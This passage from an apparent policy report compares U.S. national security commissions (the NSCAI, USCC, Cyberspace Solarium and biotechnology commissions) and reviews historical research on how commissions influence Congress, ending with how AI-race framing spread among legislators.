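| | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission | AI Futures Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Form | Recommendation to Congress | Executive order | Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA |
| Goal | Build AGI before China | Use AI to speed up science | Prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including AGI |
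| Main participants | Private companies under federal contracts | Energy Department and its national laboratories | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Money | Requested, with no amount | Depends on appropriations | None provided in the section |

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, in an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a shared platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 270 days to show that the platform worked on at least one problem.

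The Genesis Mission's goal is to apply AI to selected scientific problems, and it can succeed without AGI. The commission wanted AGI, a single system that could do any intellectual task. The two projects overlap because both need large amounts of computing power and cooperation from technology companies, and because better AI for science could help researchers build more general systems.

The Manhattan Project comparison is poor evidence that the commission inspired the mission. The Energy Department traces its origins to the Manhattan Project and still runs the laboratory at Los Alamos, so its officials could easily have made the comparison on their own. Berg and Ho noted in July 2025 that the department had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for months. Helberg is a possible link because he joined the administration as an under secretary of state in October 2025, but he worked in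 a different department, and the order came only weeks after he joined.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) deals with AGI directly. It creates a committee responsible for a policy on how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence." The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and what computing infrastructure they would need. It must also plan how commanders could override AI systems and how the military could defend itself against an enemy's AGI. The section doesn't define AGI, which could make it hard for the committee to judge how close anyone is to building it.

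Section 1535 enacts no part of the commission's recommendation. It contains no program to build AGI, no multiyear contracts for AI companies and no DX rating. Congress instead assigned the Pentagon work that the commission had left out, such as planning for safety and human control.

The commission may have helped make AGI a respectable subject for a defense bill, but the text of section 1535 doesn't show that it did. By 2025 the leading AI companies were talking openly about AGI, and legislators could have picked up the term from them. The committee also looks more like the steering committee the NSCAI proposed in 2020 than anything the USCC recommended.

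Congress also told the committee to assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries, the question the USCC should have answered before it called for a race. The committee's report is due in January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. But by mid-2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee. The committee's legal authority expires at the end of 2027.

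## How the Cyberspace Solarium Commission compares

Congress created the Solarium and the NSCAI in the same act, and both commissions relied on the NDAA to get their proposals into law. Their designs differed, and the Solarium has a somewhat better record. The Solarium counted 27 provisions in the fiscal 2021 NDAA that drew on 25 of its recommendations. The NSCAI's figure for that act was 19.

### The members and the March 2020 report

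The commission took its name from Project Solarium, an exercise President Eisenhower ordered in 1953. Teams developed competing strategies toward the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower adopted a blend of them, according to the law firm memo *Highly Anticipated Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report Recommends Major Overhaul*. The new commission also worked in groups, dividing its work among three task forces, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coronavirus pandemic delays urgently needed action on US cybersecurity* (2020).

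The Solarium Commission's co-chairs were Senator Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. The other two legislators were Senator Ben Sasse and Representative Jim Langevin. The four executive branch members came from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The six outside members included Tom Fanning, who ran the electric utility Southern Company, and Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency.

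Having officials as members probably helped the commission learn early which ideas the agencies would resist. But it gave those agencies a say in advice about their own powers. For example, the commission recommended strengthening the FBI's cyber mission and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

The commissioners and staff held about 30 meetings and 300 interviews, according to Paul, Weiss' *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Final Report and Recommendations Could Have Implications* (2020). They published their report on March 11, 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Its 82 recommendations supported a strategy the commission called layered cyber deterrence, which meant persuading other countries to behave better online, making American systems harder to attack, and penalizing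 attackers. The strategy included a Pentagon concept called "defend forward." The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *March 2020 CSC Report* (2020) describes this as disrupting hostile cyber operations without resorting to armed conflict.

The pandemic delayed the commission's first public testimony on the report until May 13, as PubKGroup noted. By then Congress was already working on the defense bill. The legislators on the commission had planned from the start to push for its recommendations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What the Cyberspace Solarium report means for the private sector*, and they had draft text to give their colleagues.

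### What Congress enacted

In the fiscal 2021 NDAA, Congress created a National Cyber Director, required a national cyber exercise every two years, and wrote into law which agencies are responsible for helping to protect each critical industry. It also adopted the recommendation for a plan to keep the economy running after a devastating attack, but this did not achieve much. The Biden administration delivered the plan in 2023, and Ma and Montgomery (2025) complained in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* that it largely dismissed the weaknesses in emergency planning that had worried Congress.

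If all 25 enacted recommendations came from the March report, the Solarium's success rate in that act was 30 percent, compared with about 24 percent for the NSCAI. At the NSCAI's rate, the Solarium would have had 20 recommendations enacted, five fewer than it did. Each commission counted its own successes, and a slightly stricter reading of either list could close the gap between the two rates or double it.

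Later laws added more. The infrastructure act of 2021 created a fund for responding to major cyber attacks, and the fiscal 2023 NDAA gave legal status to the State Department's new cyber bureau.

Congress has not acted on several of the more ambitious proposals. It has not created a Bureau of Cyber Statistics or revived the Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave legislators technical advice. Neither chamber has put cybersecurity under a single committee, which would have required existing committees to give up some of their power.

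### The yearly scores

The Solarium closed as a government body in December 2021 and continued as CSC 2.0, a nonprofit project funded mostly by FDD, according to CPO Magazine. Mark Montgomery, who ran the commission's staff, runs the project. Every year it grades progress on the commission's recommendations, a job Congress gave the commission in the fiscal 2021 NDAA.

CSC 2.0 rates a recommendation as "implemented" if Congress has passed it into law, the President has issued an executive order, or someone has taken "other definitive action." A recommendation is "nearing implementation" if it is partly in force or has a clear path to approval. It is "on track" if officials are considering it or there are other signs of progress. The two lowest grades cover proposals that have stalled.

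The table shows the grades for the 82 recommendations of March 2020, with the numbers worked back from the project's percentages.

| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 (22.0%) | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| 2022 | 25 (30.5%) | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 2023 | 33 (40.2%) | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 39 (47.6%) | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 2025 | 29 (35.4%) | 28 | 14 | 11 |

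These scores differ from a count of laws. In 2021 the project rated only 18 recommendations as implemented, although Congress had already enacted provisions from 25. Some of the 25 may have come from papers the commission published after March 2020, and the graders probably considered others only partly implemented.

The share of the commission's recommendations that had been implemented fell in 2025 for the first time in five assessments. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* (2025) put the fall at roughly 13 percent, but it was 12 percentage points, so about a quarter of the recommendations previously graded as implemented lost that grade. CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* reported declines in every category, but the lower categories grew as recommendations were downgraded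 into them.

The Trump administration weakened some of the Solarium's reforms without a repeal by Congress. For example, the recommendation for a State Department cyber bureau went from fully to partially implemented because the administration cut the bureau's funding and staff, though the law establishing it remained in force. The administration also closed a center that combined intelligence on cyber threats. The Biden administration had reestablished that center without a new statute. About a third of CISA's workforce left or lost their jobs.

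A count of statutes would not show most of this decline. The NSCAI's figure of 19 is such a count, and it has stayed the same even though some of what it includes has lapsed. Under CSC 2.0's method, the NSCAI's score would have fallen too.

Montgomery's team has an interest in showing that the commission's advice succeeded, and it sometimes overstates the results. Ma and Montgomery wrote that "more than three-quarters" of all 116 recommendations, including those in later papers, were implemented or nearly so, but their chart shows 79, or 68 percent. They did report the 2025 reversal prominently, and CPO Magazine described their criticism of the Trump administration as a departure from the project's earlier general support.

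In July 2026 CSC 2.0's *Our Work* page still listed the October 2025 assessment as the latest, but the project remained active. In April, Montgomery (2026) gave a House subcommittee six recommendations for improving CISA's work with companies. That November, in the CyberScoop opinion piece *Government tech debt is a national security risk*, he urged the incoming cyber leaders in Congress to replace outdated federal computer systems.

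### How Congress created the National Cyber Director

The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator until May 2018, when John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished the job. Bolton could abolish it because the coordinator was part of the National Security Council staff and no statute protected the position. The Solarium Commission proposed a replacement position that would be harder to abolish.

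1. In March 2020 the commission recommended a National Cyber Director, confirmed by the Senate, with an office in the Executive Office of the President. The Congressional Research Service noted that the commission used the US Trade Representative as a model.

2. In June, Langevin, Gallagher and several colleagues introduced a bill to create the office. One of them was Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House Oversight Committee. Her committee had jurisdiction over the proposal and held a hearing on it in July.

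3. The House added the proposal to its fiscal 2021 defense bill that month. The Senate's version called only for an independent study of the idea.

4. Negotiators adopted the House's approach, and it became section 1752 of the act. Trump vetoed the whole bill over other issues, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021.

5. President Biden nominated Chris Inglis, one of the Solarium's commissioners, as the first director, and the Senate confirmed him in June 2021.

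6. The office had very little money until November, when Congress gave it $21 million in the infrastructure act.

Nextgov describes the commission's legislators as the "backbone" of the effort. But Langevin had wanted a similar office for a decade. In 2010 the House adopted an amendment to that year's defense bill, by Langevin and Representative Diane Watson, that would have created one, but the final act left it out.

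So the commission did not originate the idea. This is still one of the better cases for its influence, because the same legislator had earlier failed to pass much the same proposal in the same kind of bill without a commission behind him. By 2020 he had a bipartisan report, a Republican partner who had helped write it, and a committee chair as a cosponsor. But foreign hackers had also done far more damage by then, and Bolton's decision had left an obvious vacancy.

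The office has lasted, but its powers are limited. Ma and Montgomery found that the director can review agencies' cyber budgets but cannot make them follow a common spending plan. The director also lacks a mandate to reconcile conflicting cyber regulations. "We're good at standing up things," Jiwon Ma told Nextgov, but she thought the government had not kept reassessing the office's needs as it grew.

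Sean Cairncross, the third director, took office in August 2025, and his work now extends to AI. In October 2026 he warned against overregulating AI and called for closer cooperation with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

### Which differences could explain the results

| | NSCAI | Solarium |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting legislators as members | None | Four |
| Executive branch officials as members | None | Four |
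| Draft bill text | Yes, for many proposals | Yes, for 54 of 82 recommendations |
| Timing of main proposals | Batches from March 2020 to March 2021 | Mostly March 2020 |
| Successor project | Yes, with its own agenda | Yes, with yearly scores for the old recommendations |
| Topics | Defense, research, chips, education, immigration, civil liberties | Cyber defense, diplomacy, elections, industry rules |

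The Solarium's members included King, Langevin and Gallagher, legislators who could promote its proposals from inside the armed services committees. This advantage over the NSCAI was limited for military measures, because the NSCAI also benefited from Langevin's position even though he was not one of its members. His subcommittee wrote the House provision on the Joint AI Center.

Legislators on a commission should matter more for civilian proposals, which need support from other committees. The NSCAI had no commissioner in the House who could recruit an early sponsor like Maloney for the White House office it proposed, the Technology Competitiveness Council. Sasse, a Solarium commissioner, was one of the senators behind the council, but an experienced sponsor was not enough to get it established. The council would also have been responsible for all technology policy, while the cyber director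 replaced a job already familiar in Washington.

Both commissions supplied draft text, and Congress copied some of the NSCAI's wording closely. This may explain why both did fairly well in the fiscal 2021 act, but it doesn't explain the difference between them well. The Solarium did offer text for a large share of its recommendations, which may have helped with the less prominent ones.

The commissions' successor projects cannot explain the commissions' results in the fiscal 2021 act, because both commissions were still open when Congress wrote it. The projects could have influenced later laws. CSC 2.0 has written to appropriators about funding and to the negotiators on the fiscal 2024 NDAA about that bill's provisions. In the fiscal 2023 act, Congress gave the State Department's cyber bureau its legal basis but dropped the NSCAI's digital reserve corps. However, the House had passed an earlier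 version of the cyber bureau bill in January 2018, before the Solarium existed.

Yearly scores of the Solarium's recommendations show how many the graders considered complete in 2024. The NSCAI has no similar series, and its successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has concentrated on new proposals. The Solarium's scores therefore affect how the two records look as well as what happens in Congress, and the NSCAI's later successes may be harder to see.

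The Solarium Commission's recommendations covered a wide range of topics, including a national privacy law and legal liability for companies that assemble insecure products. But many of its proposals gave a new duty to an existing agency, and it did not ask Congress to multiply a research budget or raise immigration limits.

The same legislators and staff promoted all of the Solarium Commission's recommendations, yet those that would have regulated companies or taken power from congressional committees did much worse than those that reorganized agencies. The difficulty of the proposals can explain this pattern more easily than the commission's membership or drafting can.

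The Solarium Commission published most of its advice before either chamber had finished its fiscal 2021 bill. Nearly half of the NSCAI's first 78 recommendations came in July, when the House was already debating its bill. This difference in timing alone could account for a gap of five recommendations.

A sudden crisis is less likely to explain the first result. Both chambers had passed the final defense bill before the public learned, on December 13, 2020, of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence got into several federal agencies. The hack and the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 may have helped the Solarium with later laws.

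Comparing two commissions cannot show which explanation is right, because they differed in several ways at once. The Solarium had legislators as members, made earlier and cheaper proposals, and was exempt from the openness rules that courts applied to the NSCAI. Any of these could have produced the small difference in the fiscal 2021 act. The legislators were also not chosen at random, since Langevin had worked on cybersecurity for years. A better test would compare many commissions with and without legislators and account for how difficult their proposals were.

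### The biotechnology commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. Like the Solarium Commission, it included four sitting legislators: Senator Todd Young, who chaired it, Senator Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. Eric Schmidt was also a member.

The commission published its main report in April 2025. It warned that China was close to dominating biotechnology and asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years. Its 49 recommendations included a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, whose director would coordinate many agencies. Legislators on the commission introduced bills to create the office within days.

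Congress enacted part of the commission's advice in the fiscal 2026 NDAA that December. The commission had advised stopping companies that work with national security and health agencies from relying on certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The NDAA included a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from biotechnology companies that the government considers a security concern, and federal contracts that depend on their products. Gallagher, the former Solarium co-chair, had introduced the House bill in January 2024, more than a year before the commission's report, so the commission was adding support to a proposal that was already well advanced.

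The act, the first defense bill after the biotechnology commission reported, did not create the coordination office. The Solarium had won a similar White House office in 2020, and both commissions had four legislators to argue for their proposals. The failure suggests that putting legislators on a commission is not enough to get its main proposal enacted, although this was only one bill, and the Trump administration was shrinking much of the government that year.

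## What historical studies find about the influence of commissions

Political scientists and historians have studied larger groups of commissions, mostly on defense and intelligence, that came before the NSCAI and the Solarium. The most thorough of these studies found that commissions formed after a disaster or scandal often lead to reform, while those formed in calmer times usually don't. Researchers still disagree about how often commissions succeed, mainly because they measure success differently.

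### Four explanations for commissions

Scholars have four main explanations of what commissions do. They may supply expertise, broker agreement, give politicians cover for unpopular decisions, or delay action.

Colton Campbell argued in *Discharging Congress* (2002) that legislators delegate work to congressional commissions to obtain expertise, reduce their workload and avoid blame. In a law article on investigative commissions, Gillett similarly links Congress's use of outside experts since 2001 to political and scheduling pressures on its members.

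In a 2004 article on presidential commissions, the political scientist Amy Zegart sorted them by purpose. Agenda commissions try to win public support for a policy, information commissions give officials facts and ideas, and "political constellation" commissions bring rival interests together to work out an agreement. On this view, the laws that follow a commission are not always a good measure of its success, since an information commission may have done its job if an agency uses its findings.

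Other scholars are more cynical. Kitts (2005), in *Presidential Commissions and National Security*, studied five panels from Pearl Harbor to September 11 and argued that presidents use them to deflect criticism and keep control of policy. Four of the five followed catastrophes or scandals, according to *Commission the Truth*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book. Lupo (2014), in *What Happened to the 9/11 Commission*, compared the 9/11 Commission with earlier commissions on race riots. She concluded that they all "managed" a crisis without understanding it, and that little policy change followed.

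A commission can do several of these things at once, but each theory makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Theory | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Expertise | New ideas and good analysis win adoption, even if the members are divided |
| Agreement | Old ideas that had stalled succeed once a bipartisan panel endorses them, and divided reports fail |
| Political cover | Leaders adopt unpopular steps that they had already accepted in private |
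| Delay | Pressure fades while the commission works, and even a unanimous report changes nothing |

The 1983 Social Security reform fits the political cover theory. The program was about to run short of money, and any solution would anger voters. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama (2011) credits a commission chaired by Alan Greenspan with giving the Reagan White House and congressional Democrats the cover to compromise.

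The Kerner Commission partly fits the theory that presidents appoint commissions to delay action. President Johnson appointed it after the 1967 Detroit riots, and its report produced no significant change in policy. But the report drew attention to the subject, selling more than two million copies, and embarrassed Johnson by implying that his social programs were not working.

A president's motive for creating a commission also doesn't determine what it achieves. In early 2004, after inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission to defuse the issue before his reelection campaign. It reported in March 2005, after the election, but Bush still pressed agencies to act on its 74 proposals. Within a year, the Justice Department had a national security division, and the FBI had a national security branch whose budget a new intelligence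 director partly controlled. FBI Director Robert Mueller had opposed the change to his agency.

This case comes from Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), and the evidence for the commission's influence is unusually good. A senior FBI official agreed that the reorganization happened because the commission prompted Bush to insist on it. Since the FBI had resisted the reorganization, the official had little reason to exaggerate the commission's role.

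### Why the success rates differ

Three historical studies have results that look contradictory. Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study, which Tama summarizes, traced the government's response to 99 commissions. *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (Warner and McDonald 2005), written for the CIA, reviewed official studies of the intelligence agencies. Zegart later counted individual recommendations, and gives her totals in *9/11* (Zegart 2007), a blog post about her book *Spying Blind*.

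| Researcher | What the researcher counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolanin | 99 commissions | The government acted on an important recommendation from about half |
| Warner and McDonald | 14 official intelligence studies since 1947 | Four had substantial success |
| Zegart | 340 recommendations from 12 studies, 1991–2001 | 35 fully implemented (10%), 268 with no action (79%) |
| Tama | 51 national security commissions, 1981–2006 | Median influence of 2.95 on a scale of 1 to 5 |

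Much of the contradiction arises because Wolanin counts whole commissions, while Zegart counts individual recommendations. Zegart's 12 studies made an average of 28 recommendations each. If the government had adopted only the most important one from every study, Wolanin's method would give a success rate of 100 percent and Zegart's less than 4 percent.

Zegart's figures are still bleak. Most of the 35 implemented recommendations only called for more study. The advice seems to have been good, because 84 percent of the recommendations addressed four problems, including poor information sharing and weak human intelligence, that investigators later blamed for the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks. If expertise were enough to get recommendations adopted, the government should have acted on more of them. However, her sample includes think tank task forces and the FBI's own strategic plan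 as well as commissions.

Warner and McDonald's four successes are also a mixed group that includes a budget office review and a Senate committee's investigation. They found that wars helped studies gain influence. The Dulles Report of January 1949, for instance, had little effect until the Korean War broke out almost 18 months later and a new director of central intelligence used it to reorganize the CIA. The most influential studies also tended to move power toward the director or the Secretary of Defense, and a reform is easier to adopt if it strengthens someone who can push it through. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama similarly described commissions as a way for presidents to assert power over agencies.

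### Tama's study of 51 commissions

Tama studied every national security commission that reported between the start of the Reagan administration and the end of 2006. He counted a panel as a commission if it was temporary and purely advisory, included at least one private citizen, and had to report within four years. Congress created some of the panels, and the executive branch created others.

Tama measured influence in two ways. He checked whether the government adopted a commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a panel's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The average ratings ranged from 1.33 for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces to 4.61 for the 9/11 Commission. These scores appear in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012), by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues,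 in which three scholars reviewed Tama's book and he replied.

Tama found that a commission's success depended most on whether it followed a crisis, which he defined as a disaster or a government scandal. He called the other panels agenda commissions, though Zegart uses that term differently. After a crisis, politicians need to change something but may not agree on what. A unanimous report from respected members of both parties gives them a proposal they can settle on, because each side expects the other to accept it. In calmer times, agencies and interest groups that prefer existing policy can usually block change.

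Tama's explanation is mainly a version of the agreement theory. He thought that a panel's political credibility usually mattered more than its technical knowledge, and that most commission proposals were not new. He also found that narrow mandates and lobbying after the report's release helped. He found no clear evidence that short lists of recommendations do better than long ones, but journalists and legislators rarely discussed more than a handful, so a commission benefits from emphasizing its top priorities.

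Tama also found that commissions created by the executive branch did better than those created by Congress. He attributed this to their speed and less partisan membership. Congress can take so long to pass a law and choose members that the pressure for reform has faded by the time the panel reports. Congress still created 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011.

More than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied were unanimous, which he attributes partly to long private discussions and to members who are no longer seeking office. By contrast, 12 of the 18 members of the 2010 fiscal commission were sitting legislators, and only 11 members approved its plan. Tama thought respected former legislators would have been a better choice, although the Solarium included four sitting legislators without such a split.

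Brookings' *Government by Investigation* (2016) classifies federal investigations since 1945 using a distinction much like Tama's. It separates "police patrol" investigations, which are routine oversight, from "fire alarm" investigations, which respond to a particular event.

### Aspin-Brown and intelligence after the Cold War

Congress and President Clinton created the Aspin-Brown Commission in October 1994 to decide what the intelligence agencies should do after the Soviet Union collapsed. Les Aspin, who had lost his job as defense secretary after 18 American soldiers died in Somalia in 1993, wanted to examine the intelligence failures behind that defeat. Senator John Warner wanted to restore confidence in the CIA, whose officer Aldrich Ames had just been exposed as a Russian spy. Each planned his own inquiry until they agreed on a joint commission of 17 members, nine chosen by the President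 and eight by congressional leaders.

*The Aspin-Brown Intelligence Inquiry* (Johnson 2004) is an insider's account by a member of the commission's staff. The commission was well equipped to supply expertise, since nine of its 17 staff members had worked in the intelligence agencies and the research organization RAND helped plan the inquiry. But it didn't meet until more than three months after the law passed, because the White House took more than two months to name its members. Congressional leaders named theirs quickly.

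The commission reported in March 1996, after Harold Brown had succeeded Aspin as chairman. It proposed letting the director of central intelligence hand the daily running of the CIA to a deputy, but promised not to alter the director's basic relationship with the Secretary of Defense. It also supported a new satellite imagery agency that would give the Pentagon more control. Congress drew on these ideas in laws for fiscal 1997, which created the imagery agency. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow, 2012), the laws did little to change who controlled intelligence money and priorities.

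Expertise wasn't sufficient in this case. The case also fits the agreement theory poorly, because the members reached their compromise partly by avoiding the most important dispute, so their unanimous report couldn't settle it. The commission also didn't lobby hard; Brown told Tama, "We didn't make a big push."

Johnson thinks the commission achieved more than its score of 2.78 implies. He credits it with encouraging quieter changes, such as publication of the total intelligence budget and better communication between intelligence officers and policymakers. He is obviously attached to the commission, but he is right that researchers can easily miss changes inside secret agencies.

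### Hart-Rudman before September 2001

In January 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. Its main proposal was to create a national homeland security agency. The *New York Times* published no article on the warnings at the time, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing on the recommendations.

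After the September 11 attacks, journalists rediscovered the report, and Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify before the committee he chaired. Lieberman then introduced a bill based on their proposal. By the spring of 2002 Bush had decided to create a homeland security department, and Congress established it that November, combining about 22 organizations and 180,000 employees.

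The report was as expert and bipartisan before the attacks as after them, so neither expertise nor agreement can by itself explain why Congress ignored it in the summer and acted on it later. The crisis prompted Congress to act, and the commission had a proposal ready with the support of both parties. Dahl, one of Tama's reviewers, compares this to leaving an idea on a shelf for politicians to take down when they need it.

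A congressional aide told Tama that without the commission, "the department wouldn't exist." That may overstate the commission's influence, since Congress would probably have reorganized something after the September 11 attacks, though it might not have chosen this design. In the book, Tama more cautiously credits the commission with shaping the department's establishment.

The case also shows how much a commission's measured success can depend on the cutoff date. The law passed about 22 months after the report, just inside Tama's two-year limit. If the attacks had come six months later and Congress had taken as long to respond, the same proposal would have counted as a failure. It would have been a failure in either case under Zegart's measure, which counts only action before the attacks.

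### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 despite opposition from the Bush administration. The commission had ten members, five from each party, and published a unanimous report in July 2004. Its best-known proposals were a director of national intelligence to oversee all the spy agencies and a national counterterrorism center to combine their information.

Both ideas had been proposed before. In 1971 a budget office report by James Schlesinger suggested creating the director's position. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended something similar in a review he presented to officials in early 2002, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld objected strongly. In December 2002 a joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees made creating the position its first recommendation. Bush set up a smaller center on terrorist threats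 and put off the rest.

Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director, had helped write a private proposal for the counterterrorism center in 2002. Several commissioners also favored a national intelligence director from the start, including Tim Roemer, who had served on the joint inquiry. The commission therefore mostly chose among existing proposals.

Bush endorsed an intelligence director within two weeks of the report, but Congress and the administration changed the plan considerably:

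- The commission wanted the director in the White House. Congress created a separate office, partly because Democrats blamed White House pressure for the false intelligence about Iraq.
- The commission wanted to publish the total intelligence budget so that Congress could take it out of the Pentagon's. Bush refused.
- The commission wanted the director to have strong control over money and senior appointments. The Pentagon's allies in Congress weakened these powers.

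The bill was stuck before the November election and nearly failed afterwards. Zelikow says that Bush saved it by making it his first legislative priority for the rest of the session, and it became law in December 2004, five months after the report. He concludes that the commission provided "important political momentum" but that others had more influence on the law's final form. This judgment is persuasive because Zelikow was the commission's executive director and had an incentive to claim more credit.

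The joint inquiry and the 9/11 Commission provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this research. Both investigated the same attack and proposed the same kind of office, but only the commission's proposal led to a law. The inquiry consisted of sitting legislators, some of whom wrote harsh dissents. The commissioners chose not to write minority opinions, and after the commission closed, they used private money to keep lobbying for its proposals. This fits the agreement theory well, though the commission also had better timing. It reported during a presidential election campaign, when the failure to find Iraqi weapons had added to the pressure on the intelligence agencies.

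The 9/11 Commission doesn't fit all of Tama's findings. It had the highest influence score of the 51 commissions in his study, even though it was a congressional panel with a broad mandate, and he associates both traits with less influence. Tama accepts that a commission's own conduct can outweigh the conditions of its creation. The theory that commissions serve to delay action fits this case even less well, and Lupo's expectation that independent commissions will generally bring little change is hard to reconcile with the reorganization of intelligence that followed, the largest since 1947.

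Skeptics have a better argument about the quality of the commission's proposals. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* argues that the commission never carefully analyzed whether centralizing intelligence would help. Agencies that work closely together may share information better but also become more likely to make the same mistake. According to the article, politicians wanted visible change and adopted the idea that was available. This is compatible with Tama's findings, because even a proposal that isn't good policy can serve as a focal point.

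### What this research can't settle

The hardest problem in measuring a commission's influence is knowing what would have happened without it. A disaster can lead to a commission and also put politicians under pressure to act, so reforms that follow a crisis commission might have happened anyway. Tama used statistics to separate the effects of crises, mandates and sponsors, but every case in his data had a commission. A study of whether commissions matter would also need similar disasters after which the government didn't appoint one. Congress can legislate without a commission's prompting, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks.

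Interviews with opponents of a reform help to fill this gap, as in the Robb-Silberman case. Interviews that ask participants to rate their own work are less helpful. Tama also interviewed officials outside the commissions, but each panel received between two and 20 ratings, with a median of six. The Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08, above Aspin-Brown's 2.78, even though the government adopted none of Bremer's main proposals in the following year and a half. If six people rated Aspin-Brown, one of them changing a 2 to a 4 would have erased the difference.

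What counts as a crisis is also partly a matter of judgment. The Aspin-Brown commission followed a military disaster and a spy scandal, which seem to meet Tama's definition. But in his reply to the reviewers, Tama attributed the weak results of most intelligence commissions in the 1990s to the absence of a major crisis. If a researcher calls a crisis major partly because reform followed, the finding becomes circular.

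Adoption is also a weak measure of influence. Tama counts partial adoption as success and doesn't assess whether a reform worked, reasoning that a commission has usually closed before agencies carry out its advice. That is fair to the commission, but whether the reform worked is what the public most needs to know. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, gives the example of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which grew out of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. In 2012 he described it as "virtually invisible" under two presidents.

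The samples also lean toward dramatic cases. All eight of Tama's main case studies concern terrorist threats or attacks, and Kitts chose five famous panels. Tama expected his argument to apply to other subjects but tested it only on national security, where reforms rarely affect voters' taxes or benefits. The Congressional Research Service notes that commissions often differ greatly in organization and powers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one feature. Just Security's comparison of investigative commissions created by Congress likewise calls the relationship between design, members and political support "elusive."

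Much of this evidence is also old. The data in Tama's *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013) end in January 2009, and Congress has become more polarized since then. Tama expected polarization to make bipartisan commissions more valuable, but it could equally make their members less willing to agree.

### An inference about the AI commissions

None of these studies covers the NSCAI or measures the USCC's influence, so applying them to either commission is inference. The NSCAI was a congressional commission with a broad mandate and was not prompted by an immediate crisis. Tama's findings suggest that such a commission would have limited success, especially with its large proposals, and that is roughly what happened. The main exception was the chip subsidies, which passed during a worldwide shortage. However, the Solarium had similar disadvantages and did somewhat better, which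 is a reason for caution about this inference. The Hart-Rudman case suggests some of the NSCAI's failed proposals, such as the White House technology council, could still return after a serious AI incident if someone in Congress takes them up. The USCC falls outside Tama's definition because it is permanent, but permanence could help it in a crisis because its proposals would be current. Its ideas for restricting Chinese AI models would probably have their best chance then, whether or not they were the right response.

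## Whether commissions change how Congress frames AI

Members of Congress from both parties describe AI policy as a race that the United States must win against China. The NSCAI and the USCC used this framing and may have helped spread it, but they didn't invent it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) recounts that Senator Ted Cruz warned against "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China" in the fall of 2016, almost two years before Congress created the NSCAI. By January 2026 the language was so common that Representative Blake Moore worried members were repeating it without a strategy.

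### How the influence would work

The argument that a commission changes how legislators think has four steps:

1. The commission defines the problem, as the NSCAI did when it called the country unprepared to compete with China.
2. It supplies phrases that members and their staff can reuse in speeches, bills and the titles of hearings.
3. It supplies witnesses and draft text. The NSCAI wrote draft executive orders as well as bills. The House Science Committee's website also carries NSCAI's *Interim Report* as an attachment under Schmidt's name.
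4. Its members and staff take other jobs, where they keep making the same argument.

The second step is the hardest to trace. A researcher can match copied bill text word for word, but a senator who says America must "win" could have gotten that language from many sources.

The word "democratize" is a slightly better marker of a commission's influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) cites researcher Meredith Whittaker's complaint that the NSCAI presented a national research infrastructure as "democratizing" access to AI, when the money would also serve the industry's interests. The task force that Congress set up to plan the infrastructure put "Democratizing" in the title of its 2023 report. It may have taken the word from the commission, but Stanford's AI institute was promoting the same project and could also have been the source.

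### The language of the two commissions

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opened the NSCAI's final report, Schmidt and Work warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the country to "embrace the AI competition" and win it. The NSCAI chairs had described a "fierce contest between authoritarianism and democracy" in an earlier letter.
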